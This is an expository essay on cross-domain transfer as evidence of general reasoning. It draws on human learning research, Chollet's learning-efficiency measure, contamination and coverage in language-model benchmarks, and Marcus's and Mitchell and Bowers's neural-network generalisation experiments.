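# Cross-domain transfer as a test of general reasoning ability

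## What does it mean for a system to transfer what it has learned?

Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task that results from learning another kind. Psychologists have studied it in people since about 1900, mostly to find out whether learning a school subject improves other abilities. Computer scientists now study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In both fields, many researchers treat transfer from one subject to a distant one as a sign of general reasoning ability, because a learner that has only picked up methods specific to mathematics should not improve at law.

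An experiment at the University of Illinois is typical of how researchers test for transfer. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model further on 40,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. They compared its scores before and after this training on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Four covered mathematics, seven covered programming, and five covered fields that depend on broad knowledge, including law, medicine and finance. Accuracy rose by 3.13 percentage points in mathematics but fell by 1.81 points across the other twelve benchmarks. Programming scores rose, so the whole fall came from the benchmarks that depend on broad knowledge.

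Measuring transfer requires comparing the trained model with its earlier version. A model that answers 60 percent of law questions correctly after studying mathematics may have answered 65 percent correctly before. Researchers call the earlier version the base model and report the difference. Hu and colleagues weighted each benchmark by its number of questions and test runs, so the largest benchmark has the most influence on a domain's figure. Later experiments use much the same design with bigger models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts from models with 12 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion for the Illinois model, and trains them on 48,000 mathematics problems. It still describes the extent of transfer as "actively debated".

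### How a language model is trained

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection, and each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of its parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model writes fluently and has broad knowledge, but developers have not yet adapted it to any particular job.

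The model is then trained further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks each one, and the training procedure makes the kinds of answer that passed more likely. The program may check whether a final number is right, a proof is valid or a piece of code passes its tests. Many transfer experiments start from mathematics and programming, in large part because a computer can mark the answers. Hu and colleagues used this kind of reinforcement learning in their transfer experiments.

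Researchers disagree about how much a model learns after pretraining. *Controllable AI* (2026) attributes a model's general capabilities to pretraining and describes supervised fine-tuning mostly as elicitation, meaning that it brings out and formats abilities the model already had. But fine-tuning can also teach new abilities. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics with no pretraining still wrote coherent reasoning in reply to a competition problem, so it must have learned everything, including language, from fine-tuning. When a pretrained model's programming scores rise after mathematics training, the training may have taught it a new skill that serves both subjects or made an existing programming skill easier to use.

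This is why "never seen in training" has to cover every stage of training. When Hu and colleagues call law an unseen domain, they mean that the 40,000 problems contained no law. Their base model had already been through pretraining, and DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released it, had then fine-tuned it on reasoning written by a larger model. (Many writers use "base model" only for the product of pretraining, but in a transfer experiment it means whatever model the experimenters started from.) Its earlier training data almost certainly included legal text. The experiment can still show how mathematics training affected performance on law, but it cannot show how the model performs on a subject absent from all its training.

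Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on, because most developers don't release their pretraining data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. Its team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, published the data for every training stage of a family of models. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. About 76 percent of the mix was web pages, 14 percent scientific papers, 7 percent computer code and 2.6 percent web pages on mathematics. Pretraining therefore included roughly 400 billion tokens of code. "Midtraining" then added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, before the supervised and reinforcement learning stages. A researcher who fine-tunes this model on mathematics and then tests it on code is therefore testing it on a domain it has already been trained on.

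For one set of reinforcement learning experiments, Ettinger and colleagues compared the new training problems with the pretraining and midtraining data and removed the overlap. They were concerned that if a model has already seen the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its score as much as rewards based on correctness, and the experimenter will mistakenly credit the gain to reinforcement learning.

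### Domains, features and distance

A domain is a group of tasks that researchers class together by convention, and how they group the tasks can affect the result of a transfer test. Hu and colleagues regard mathematics and programming as alike because solutions in both follow definite logical steps, and they set both apart from law, medicine and finance, where answers take more interpretation. If they had counted mathematics and programming as a single domain, the average outside the training domain would have fallen further, because the programming gains would no longer have offset part of the loss.

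A feature is a property of an input that a learner can represent and use, such as a colour, a word or a digit in a given position. A novel feature is one that appears in the test but not in anything the learner learned from. Suppose a program has learned addition from numbers no larger than 99. The sum 247 + 512 contains a novel feature, a digit in the hundreds place, although the domain is still arithmetic. By contrast, if a model has studied only mathematics since pretraining, a question about contract law is in a new domain for that stage of training, but every word in it is familiar. Tests with novel features are the strictest kind, but deciding when a feature is new to a neural network, such as a language model, takes some care.

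In-distribution and out-of-distribution describe where the test questions come from. If a team collects 50,000 math competition problems, trains on 40,000 of them picked at random and tests on the rest, the test is in-distribution, because one process produced both sets. If the team tests on math problems that a different organization wrote for another exam, the test is out-of-distribution, even though the domain is the same. So an out-of-distribution test need not involve a new domain. The abbreviation OOD can be confusing because it usually stands for out-of-distribution, but Hu and colleagues use it for out-of-domain.

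Transfer is positive when learning one thing improves performance on another and negative when it worsens it. The Illinois model showed both. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a well-known human example of negative transfer from the psychologists Luchins and Luchins (1970). Participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. One group first solved five problems that could all be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off the first jar's volume once and the third jar's volume twice. Participants then got problems that also had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for example, the practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Among adults who had practised the longer method, 74 percent used it on such problems, while every adult without that practice used the shortcut.

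Near transfer is transfer between closely related tasks, and far transfer is transfer between tasks with little in common. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or at Chinese (far). *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, puts near and far on a continuum, where applying plant biochemistry to biodiversity is near only compared with applying it to climate policy.

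### Formal discipline and identical elements

In *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013), the cognitive scientist Taatgen traces the question of transfer to Plato's *Republic*. It was the first statement of what educators later called formal discipline, the doctrine that hard subjects train the mind in general, as exercise trains a muscle. The doctrine became important to schools when Latin lost its practical uses. According to *Formal Discipline in Education*, the decline of church influence and the growth of writing in modern languages from the seventeenth century on ended the argument that people needed Latin for their work. Latin's defenders then argued that it gave students an ability they could apply to anything. They soon made the same claim for Greek and mathematics, saying that mathematics sharpened reason and the classical languages improved memory.

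The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this kind of claim with an experiment on judging areas, described in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They gave each subject a series of about 125 pieces of cut paper and asked for the area of each in square centimetres, with a card showing three squares of known size as the only aid. Thirteen of the pieces were rectangles of nearly the same proportions. Another 27 were triangles, circles and irregular figures in the same range of sizes. The subject then practised on rectangles alone for one to two thousand trials, looking up the true area after each guess. Finally, the subject judged the original pieces again.

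Practice made subjects much better at judging the areas of the rectangles they practised on. By the end, subject E. B.'s average error on these was 0.4 square centimetres. On the test rectangles, where E. B. could not check the true areas between guesses, the average error fell from 9.8 before practice to 4.1 after it. On other shapes, it fell only from 10.5 to 7.9. Five of the six subjects did better on rectangles than on other shapes, relative to where each had started. Two subjects were less accurate on the other shapes than they had been before practice.

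The sixth subject, Be., went from an average error of 28.0 to 5.2 on the untrained shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed this to a specific habit rather than the general improvement that formal discipline would predict. Be. had noticed a constant tendency to err in one direction and had learned to allow for it, which helps with a triangle as much as with a rectangle. They concluded that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned" in the two tasks. On the same principle, Latin makes French easier because many of the words are alike.

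Six people is a small sample, and the paper describes no comparison group that skipped the practice. Thorndike and Woodworth also noted that they measured only how well people did on the second task straight away. Training might not improve that initial performance but still help people learn the second task faster.

Later work produced evidence both for and against transfer. The National Research Council describes a student who practised recalling strings of digits for more than a year and went from about seven digits to 70 or more by reading them as running times he knew. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could again recall only about seven. Charles Judd's 1908 dart experiment did find transfer. Two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target under 12 inches of water, and one group also heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes the target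 appear to be somewhere else. Both groups did equally well at 12 inches, but when the target was moved to a depth of 4 inches, the children who knew about refraction did much better.

### What transfers, and how far

By the end of the century the studies still conflicted. The psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) that this was because researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges", since nobody had specified what made a given case of transfer far. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three concern the content of transfer: the kind of skill (a fixed procedure or a general principle, for example), the change in performance the researcher measures, and how much the learner has to remember unprompted. The other six concern context, meaning how much the new situation differs from the old in knowledge domain, place, time, purpose,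 social setting and modality (writing or speech, for example).

A single case of transfer can be near on one dimension and far on another. The biology review gives the example of a student who takes introductory genetics and, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that a baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge is nearly the same and only weeks have passed, but the place and purpose have changed, and the modality has changed from written exam to conversation. Not all of these dimensions carry over to language models. Moving a model from mathematics to law changes the knowledge domain a great deal but the modality hardly at all, since both tests are text, and it is unclear what a change of place would mean.

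Barnett and Ceci concluded that a single estimate of the size of far transfer makes no sense, since it averages over cases that differ in too many ways. Gobet and Sala disagree, at least about cognitive training, meaning programmes such as memory exercises, video games, chess and music lessons that aim to raise general ability. They pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants and found near transfer. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations before correction. It fell to zero once they kept only studies whose comparison group also did some activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The remaining variation between types of training was no more than chance would produce. This is strong evidence that such programmes do not improve general ability. It does not settle what years of schooling do, and the experiments mostly gave people short training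 on narrow tasks.

### What counts as an element?

Thorndike's explanation fits most of these findings, though partly because he never said exactly what an element is. It fits Judd's result only if the principle of refraction counts as an element that the two depths share. According to Taatgen, Singley and Anderson tried to make the theory precise in 1985. They defined an element as a rule of the form "in this situation, do that", wrote out the rules a person needs for each of several text-editing programs, and counted how many the programs had in common. The count predicted 33 percent transfer between editors that work line by line and one that shows a full screen, but people showed 62 percent.

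Taatgen proposes smaller elements. In his theory, a skill consists of tiny steps that move or compare single pieces of information, whatever the information is about. Two tasks that look unrelated can share many of these steps, and his computer models based on this idea match the text-editor results better than counting rules did. He also uses the theory to explain far transfer in memory and attention training, an effect that Gobet and Sala estimate to be zero.

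Smaller elements let the theory explain more transfer but make it harder to refute. If an element is as small as "compare two items", practically any two tasks share one, and a theorist can always find one afterwards to account for a success. If elements are large, the theory predicts too little transfer. Whatever the size of the elements, the theory allows no transfer to a task that shares none with anything the learner has learned, so every success on a new problem would be evidence that the problem was partly familiar.

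When a problem has a novel feature, the learner has no knowledge of that feature to transfer. It must rely on what it knows about the familiar parts of the problem, or on a method for dealing with unfamiliar things that it learned on other material. In the first case, it is reusing what it knew about those parts. The second is closer to what people mean by general ability, but the method is itself something the old tasks and the new one share, so Thorndike would have called it an identical element.

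## Why would success on new problems show general ability?

Researchers who treat transfer as a sign of general ability rely on an argument that rules out practice as the explanation:

1. A system can become good at a task by practising that task.
2. Practice cannot explain success on a task that the system has never practised.
3. So a system that succeeds on such a task has an ability that is not tied to the task.

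Teachers put unfamiliar problems in exams for the same reason, since a student who has only memorised worked solutions will have none to reproduce.

Success on a new problem makes general ability more likely but doesn't prove it. An ability that reaches beyond one task may still reach only a few others. A pocket calculator gives the right answer to sums nobody has typed into it before, but it can do only arithmetic. Some of the success may also come from practice on related tasks, which helped most of Thorndike and Woodworth's subjects. How strongly success supports general ability depends on how well the system could have done without that ability.

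### Why a high score is not enough

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this argument. He began with the history of computer chess. In the 1970s many researchers thought that playing chess well required the full range of human thought. The computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that it involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves, but researchers learned very little about human thought from its success. The program and the knowledge that went into it were useful only for similar board games.

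According to Chollet, chess does require general abilities in people. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so anyone who plays well must have learned, and the same ability to learn would have helped them with many other things. A machine need not acquire its skill that way. Its developers can "buy" skill, as he puts it, by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

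Chollet illustrates the second way with a simple lookup table. The table stores past situations with the right response to each, and it answers a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. Adding more would raise its score without making it any better at handling a situation unlike those it holds. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

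People have often accused critics of AI of moving the goalposts, because whenever a machine mastered something, somebody objected that it was not real thinking. Chollet answers that intelligence lies in the process that produces a skill. For a hand-written chess program, that process took place in the engineers' heads, and he writes that the program itself is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

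### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency," or how much skill a system gains at new tasks relative to what it knew beforehand and what it then had to be shown. His formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. H(S) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program S that does a task well enough, and H(S | X) is the length still needed when X is already available. The formula has four main parts.

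The scope is the set of tasks that the formula averages over. Chollet argues that no system can be good at every conceivable task, so anyone measuring intelligence has to specify which tasks count, and he recommends those that people can learn. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest rules.

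Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts to learn the task:

prior knowledge = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S)

A system's prior knowledge of a task covers only what is relevant to that task, so knowing French adds almost nothing to its prior knowledge of chess. It includes any relevant knowledge the developers built in.

Experience is the relevant, new information that the system receives at each step of training, added up and again divided by H(S). If a fast learner has understood everything after ten examples, the next ninety don't count as experience for it, though they do for a slow learner that still needs them.

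Difficulty of generalisation is the share of the solution that the training examples and the starting system leave open:

difficulty = H(S | training solution, starting system) / H(S)

Here the training solution is the shortest program that gets every training example right. (Chollet's prose describes this quantity as the part that these two things explain, but his formula gives the part they leave unexplained.) The difficulty is zero when the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on the test. Chollet gives a small example where it doesn't, in which a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, which is wrong if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15.

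The whole formula is then:

intelligence = average over the scope of [value × skill × expected value of difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Value is a weight for how much the task matters, and skill is the level the system has to reach. The expected value is an average over the courses of training the system might go through, weighted by how likely each one is. Courses that leave the system below the required skill add nothing, so a system that reaches it only some of the time gets a lower score.

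For example, suppose the shortest good solution to a task takes 1,000 bits. A system starts with 200 of them and receives 300 more in training, and the training solution and the starting system together leave 400 bits of the solution unspecified. The fraction is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. A slower learner that starts with the same knowledge but needs 600 bits of experience gets 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. If a developer writes the complete solution into a third system, its prior knowledge is 1 and the difficulty is 0, so the fraction is 0 even though the system does the task perfectly, which illustrates Chollet's point about high scores.

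Nobody can calculate these figures for a real system, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, so Chollet proposes using approximations. He also considers it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. This severely restricts comparisons of language models, whose pretraining gives them a great deal of unmeasured knowledge.

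The formula also assumes that a system starts each task afresh, carrying over nothing from the one before, so it does not measure transfer between tasks. Chollet does offer a companion measure that comes closer, the difficulty of going from a first task to a second:

H(second solution | first solution) / H(second solution)

The figure is low when the solution to the first task contains most of the solution to the second. This amounts to an exact definition of what Thorndike and Woodworth meant by identical elements, but nobody can compute this figure either.

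The argument from transfer depends only on the claim that a system which learns new things efficiently is showing one kind of general ability. It does not require the stronger claim that intelligence is the same thing as learning efficiency, which is disputed. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, objects that the everyday idea of intelligence is too sprawling to reduce to learning efficiency, but grants that learning efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet himself says that other definitions may be equally valid.

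### How much does one success show?

How strongly success on a new problem supports general ability depends mainly on coverage, meaning how densely the training data sample the kind of task in the test. In another invented example, a system is either general or narrow. A general system solves 60 percent of new problems. A narrow one also solves 60 percent if its training covered problems of that kind, but only 5 percent if it did not. Suppose the system solves a problem. The likelihood ratio is the chance of this result for a general system divided by the chance for a narrow one. It measures how far the success should shift our opinion towards generality, and a ratio of 1 means no shift.

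| Probability that training covered the problems | Chance that a narrow system solves one | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is general, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325 | 0.60 / 0.325 ≈ 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545 | 0.60 / 0.545 ≈ 1.1 | 52% |

A single success is strong evidence of general ability if coverage has been ruled out, but almost no evidence if coverage is very likely. Someone who initially gave the system a 10 percent chance of being general would raise that to 57 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second.

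Asking more questions of the same kind cannot rule out that a narrow system succeeded because its training covered that kind. Suppose the training covered either the whole kind or none of it. A narrow system with coverage would then perform exactly like a general one, however long the test was. Success can therefore be at most 1/p times as likely from a general system as from a narrow one, where p is the probability of coverage. That limit is 2 when p is one half and about 1.1 when p is nine tenths. Researchers learn more by finding out what was in the training data, or by writing problems of a kind that it could not have contained, than by making the test longer.

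Failure is weaker evidence than success in this example. With coverage ruled out, a general system fails 40 percent of the time and a narrow one 95 percent, a likelihood ratio of 0.42. Someone who was 50 percent confident that a system was general would still be about 30 percent confident after seeing it fail once.

### Other explanations of success

A system might do well in two domains because both require the same skill. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics, and it improved at programming. Keeping track of intermediate results would help with both.

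Researchers usually test for general ability in several domains that have little in common with each other or with the training domain. One narrow skill might explain a gain in programming, but it is unlikely to explain gains in programming, law and medicine together. If one skill does explain all of them, it is hard to see why it should not count as a general ability.

This answer works only if the shared skill is part of reasoning. A model that learned to state its final answer in the form that marking programs expect could gain on many benchmarks at once without reasoning any better. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers often report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself, for example by describing a good result on mathematics questions as "mathematical reasoning". Psychologists expect to have to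 establish that a test measures the intended trait, a property they call construct validity. To support a claim of general ability, researchers therefore need to check that the gain remains when the questions are presented or marked differently, as well as count the domains in which it appears.

### Other explanations of failure

A system with general ability might still fail a problem because it lacks a required fact. Someone who reasons well but has never studied law will get many legal questions wrong. In the example above, if a missing fact makes both a general and a narrow system certain to fail, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the failure gives no evidence about which kind of system it is.

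Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, regard AI systems' dependence on knowledge as a shortcoming. They find that current models reason reliably where pretraining gave them enough knowledge of the domain and where a program can check their answers. Human reasoning, they write, does not depend on knowledge in the same way, since people with no training can solve the abstract puzzles they use as tests. But those puzzles require hardly any knowledge, so they cannot show how well people reason when knowledge matters. Research on experts suggests that people rely heavily on knowledge. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, note that strong chess players rely on tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, which are of little use outside chess.

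Test designers can reduce the problem by using only knowledge that every test-taker should have. Chollet proposes four kinds that psychologists believe people have from birth or soon after: knowing that objects hold together and persist, knowing that some things pursue goals, understanding small numbers, and understanding simple geometry. A missing fact can't explain why a person fails such a test. Language models have to get this knowledge from training, and Chollet accepts that a system without it starts at a disadvantage.

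An unfamiliar format can also cause failure. Kearns cites several studies in which rewording questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted models' scores drastically. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, faced a related question with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small video games that come without instructions. On one game, Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since far surpassed, scored 0.0 percent by itself. With a harness, software that people had written to guide its play, it scored 97.1 percent. On another game, it scored 0.0 percent with or without the harness.

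The Foundation concluded that the format had not held the model back, since the model could evidently read the screen and make the right moves. It had lacked a strategy, which the harness supplied. One could equally conclude that the first score of zero badly understated what the model could do. The right conclusion depends on whether finding a strategy is part of the ability being tested. For general ability it surely is, because a system facing a new problem will not usually be given one. A researcher who only wanted to know whether the model could play the game would be justified in using the harness.

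### The comparison with people

People are the standard example of general ability, yet they transfer skills poorly to remote tasks, as Gobet and Sala found for cognitive training. Earlier work by Sala and Gobet shows how such training can appear to succeed. On average, chess players score half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, a moderately large difference that could easily be taken as evidence that chess trains the mind.

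Experiments on children suggest otherwise. Children who had music lessons were 0.25 standard deviations ahead of children who had no special activity, but only 0.03 ahead of children who did another activity instead. For training in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tests by 0.44 standard deviations, even compared with children who did another activity. Sala and Gobet had only one chess study with that kind of comparison, and its effect was a small 0.10. They conclude that most of the apparent benefit came from things like novelty and raised expectations, and that abler people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

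Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, suggest that people who excel in several fields learn faster than others in each one, rather than carrying skill over from one to the next. If this is right, general ability does not guarantee far transfer. A person can be good at tackling unfamiliar problems and still gain nothing in Latin from studying algebra. Since people often show no such gains, a model that is trained on mathematics and does not improve in law may still have general ability. Giving it new problems and seeing how well it copes is a more direct test.

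Long schooling may raise general ability, even though short training programmes do not. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people, which found that each extra year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points. Some of the best evidence comes from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that researchers compared the areas using the military test scores of over 100,000 men and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling.

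The effect seems to shrink at later stages of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives estimates of 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education, and casts doubt on whether the last gain is real. Higher IQ scores also don't necessarily mean greater general ability. Many IQ tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach, so some of the gain may be near transfer.

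People also fail to use knowledge they already have. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had people read a story about how a military problem was solved, then gave them a medical problem that the same idea would solve. Readers tended to find the matching solution if the experimenters hinted that they should use the story. Without a hint, a failure on the medical problem would have looked like a lack of ability, when the reader had only missed the connection between the two problems. Researchers face the same ambiguity when a language model fails a question and then answers it after a small change to the prompt.

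Perfect transfer is too high a standard for a machine, since no person meets it. Chollet proposes comparing machines with people on the same tasks, at the same skill level and with similar starting knowledge, to see which needed less experience. The published figures on transfer don't allow this comparison. Studies of people report gains in standard deviations after weeks or months of an activity, while studies of models report percentage points on a benchmark after tens of thousands of problems. There is no common scale for comparing a three-point gain in a model with a gain of 0.12 standard deviations in a group of children.

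## When is a feature new to a neural network?

Researchers can seldom be sure that a network's training data left out a whole subject such as law, but they can be sure it left out a single feature if the network is small, because they know every training example. They remove the feature from all the training inputs and test the network on inputs that contain it. For decades, both supporters and critics of neural networks assumed that networks would fail this test, because they could only handle new inputs that shared features with old ones. Whether a network fails actually depends on its design and on how it encodes its inputs.

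A neural network consists of units, which hold numbers, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, one of the parameters that training adjusts. To work out a unit's value, the network multiplies the value of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds the results and usually applies one more simple function. Input units hold the problem and output units hold the answer. Many networks also have layers of hidden units in between. A unit is active when its value is not zero.

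### Copying binary numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (1998) used a task that people find trivial. The learner gets binary numbers, each paired with an identical output, so 00110 goes with 00110 and 01010 with 01010. All the training numbers are even, so they end in 0. The learner then has to give the output for 11111. Marcus reports from informal testing that adults consistently answer 11111. The final 1 is a novel feature because no training number had a 1 in that position.

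He gave his networks a version with ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers could copy any of them, but one trained only on the even numbers answered 1111111111 with 1111111110. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference.

The rule that adjusts the weights explains the failure. In backpropagation, the standard training method, each example changes each weight by this amount:

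weight change = learning rate × error × input

The input is the value of the unit where the connection starts. For a connection to an output unit, the error is the correct value minus the network's output. Most networks also multiply the error by a factor that depends on the output unit's value. The learning rate is a small constant.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the example is 00100. The third output should be 1, but the network gives 0.4, an error of 0.6. The weight from the third input unit to the third output unit rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06. The weight from the fifth input unit to the same output changes by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0 = 0. The fifth digit of every even number is 0, so training never changes the weights from the fifth input unit, and they keep their random starting values. When the network is then given an odd number, that unit activates for the first time and adds these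 random values to the outputs.

The output side has a similar problem, because the weights leading to one output unit change independently of the errors at the others. In training, the correct value of the last output was always 0, and what the other outputs learned about copying did not affect the weights leading to it. Marcus called the two effects input independence and output independence, and together training independence.

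He did not regard the network's answer as wrong in any absolute sense, because two rules fit the training examples perfectly: copy every digit, or copy all but the last and end with 0. People prefer the first rule, but an ordinary network has no such preference.

More examples of the same kind do not help. By the same reasoning, a network with one unit per word could learn to complete "a rose is a rose" for 999 different words and still fail on the thousandth. Practice with the missing digit on another task did not help either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits, including the last. He then trained it to reverse strings, again using only even numbers, and it still could not reverse the odd ones. The last digit was new to the network in the reversal task, even though it had learned to copy that digit. People who learn that W X H becomes H X W can easily turn S O C into C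 O S.

Marcus concluded that the mind must work with symbols and variables. A variable is a placeholder, like the x in "for every x, the output is x". An operation on a variable treats all its values alike, including new ones. He argued that only a system with this machinery built in can extend such rules to arbitrary new items.

### Infants and invented words

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues published evidence that people can do this before they can talk. They played seven-month-old infants 48 three-word "sentences" of invented syllables over about two minutes. Some infants heard only ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard only ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti". All the infants then heard sentences of both kinds that contained only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer towards the loudspeaker when it played the unfamiliar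 pattern. The average was 9.0 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 for the familiar one. The infants could not have relied on which syllable tends to follow which, because they had not heard any of the test syllables during training.

But the new syllables might have shared some properties of sound with the old ones, such as voicing. The g in "ga" is voiced, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate, and the t in "ti" is not. The consonants in "ga ti ga" therefore follow the pattern voiced, voiceless, voiced, as do those in "wo fe wo". An infant who had learned only that pattern would find "wo fe fe" surprising even without noticing that syllables repeat.

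The researchers ran a second experiment to exclude this. All the training consonants were voiced, as in "le di le", so the training sentences held no information about the order of voiced and voiceless sounds. The test sentences mixed the two, as in "ba po ba". Again, 15 of 16 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. A third experiment compared ABB with AAB. Both patterns repeat a syllable immediately, so infants could not succeed just by noticing the repetition. All 16 looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern.

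The researchers proposed that infants learn algebra-like rules, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They also tried a simple recurrent network, which processes words in order and was popular among language researchers at the time. It failed because it adjusted the weights for each word separately.

Connectionists, who explain the mind in terms of such networks, accepted that the infants had generalised but not that they had learned rules. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, note that two of these critics, James McClelland and David Plaut, still held that networks generalise only through overlap, but thought the overlap could be anywhere in the network, including its hidden units.

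Critics suggested several ways infants might find such overlap. The syllables could have differed in some uncontrolled property, such as loudness. If "ti" was softer than "ga" and "fe" was softer than "wo", then "ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe" would both follow the pattern loud, soft, soft. Infants might also hear each sound relative to the one before it, or directly detect whether a sound repeats an earlier one. In that case, "same" and "different" would be features present in both training and test, and ordinary statistical learning would be enough to generalize to the new syllables. One team first trained a network to detect repeated syllables, and what it learned afterward carried over to new syllables.

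Marcus had answered this kind of proposal in advance. He wrote that if a network succeeds only because its designer chose the input code very carefully, then the code explains the success, not the network. This is a fair point about the models, but it doesn't settle what infants do, because nobody knows how an infant's brain encodes a syllable. For the infants, "wo" could have been a novel feature or a new mixture of familiar ones.

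Later work complicated the idea of an all-purpose rule learner. In 2007 Marcus and other colleagues found that infants could learn such patterns from speech but not from musical tones, instrument sounds or animal noises, unless they had first heard the pattern in speech. A mechanism that ignored what a pattern was made of should have worked equally well on syllables and animal noises, so how infants perceive the material must also matter. Neuroscience News' *Infants Are Able to Learn Abstract Rules Visually* describes an experiment at Northwestern University in which three- and four-month-old infants learned visual patterns and extended them to new sequences.

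### Sharing weights

Mitchell and Bowers showed that a network can pass the copying test without any change to the examples or the input code. They used the five-digit version, with the 16 even numbers for training and the 16 odd ones for testing. Their networks had five input units connected directly to five output units. They trained each network for 1,000 passes through the examples, counted an answer as correct only if all five digits were right, and averaged the results over 100 runs from different random starting weights.

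One network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pair of input and output units. The other was convolutional, a type that engineers developed for images, and applied the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Both learned the even numbers perfectly. On the odd numbers, the fully connected network scored 12 percent and the convolutional one 100 percent. The 12 percent presumably came from runs in which the untrained weight between the fifth input and the fifth output happened to start high enough.

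The convolutional network uses the same weight from the first input to the first output as from the fifth input to the fifth output. When training on the example 10000 improves the copying of the first digit, it also improves the copying of the fifth. The update rule is unchanged, and the fifth position still contributes nothing to training, but the other four positions' updates change the weight it will use.

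Mitchell and Bowers explain the result in terms of symmetry. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves something important unchanged. A dog is still a dog when it moves from the bottom right of a picture to the top left, even if the two images of it have no pixels in common. For a convolutional layer f and a shift T, the symmetry is:

f(Tx) = T f(x)

When shifting a network's input shifts its output by the same amount, what the network has learned at one position also holds at the others. What it has learned carries over even to a new input that doesn't resemble an old one, as long as a symmetry connects the two.

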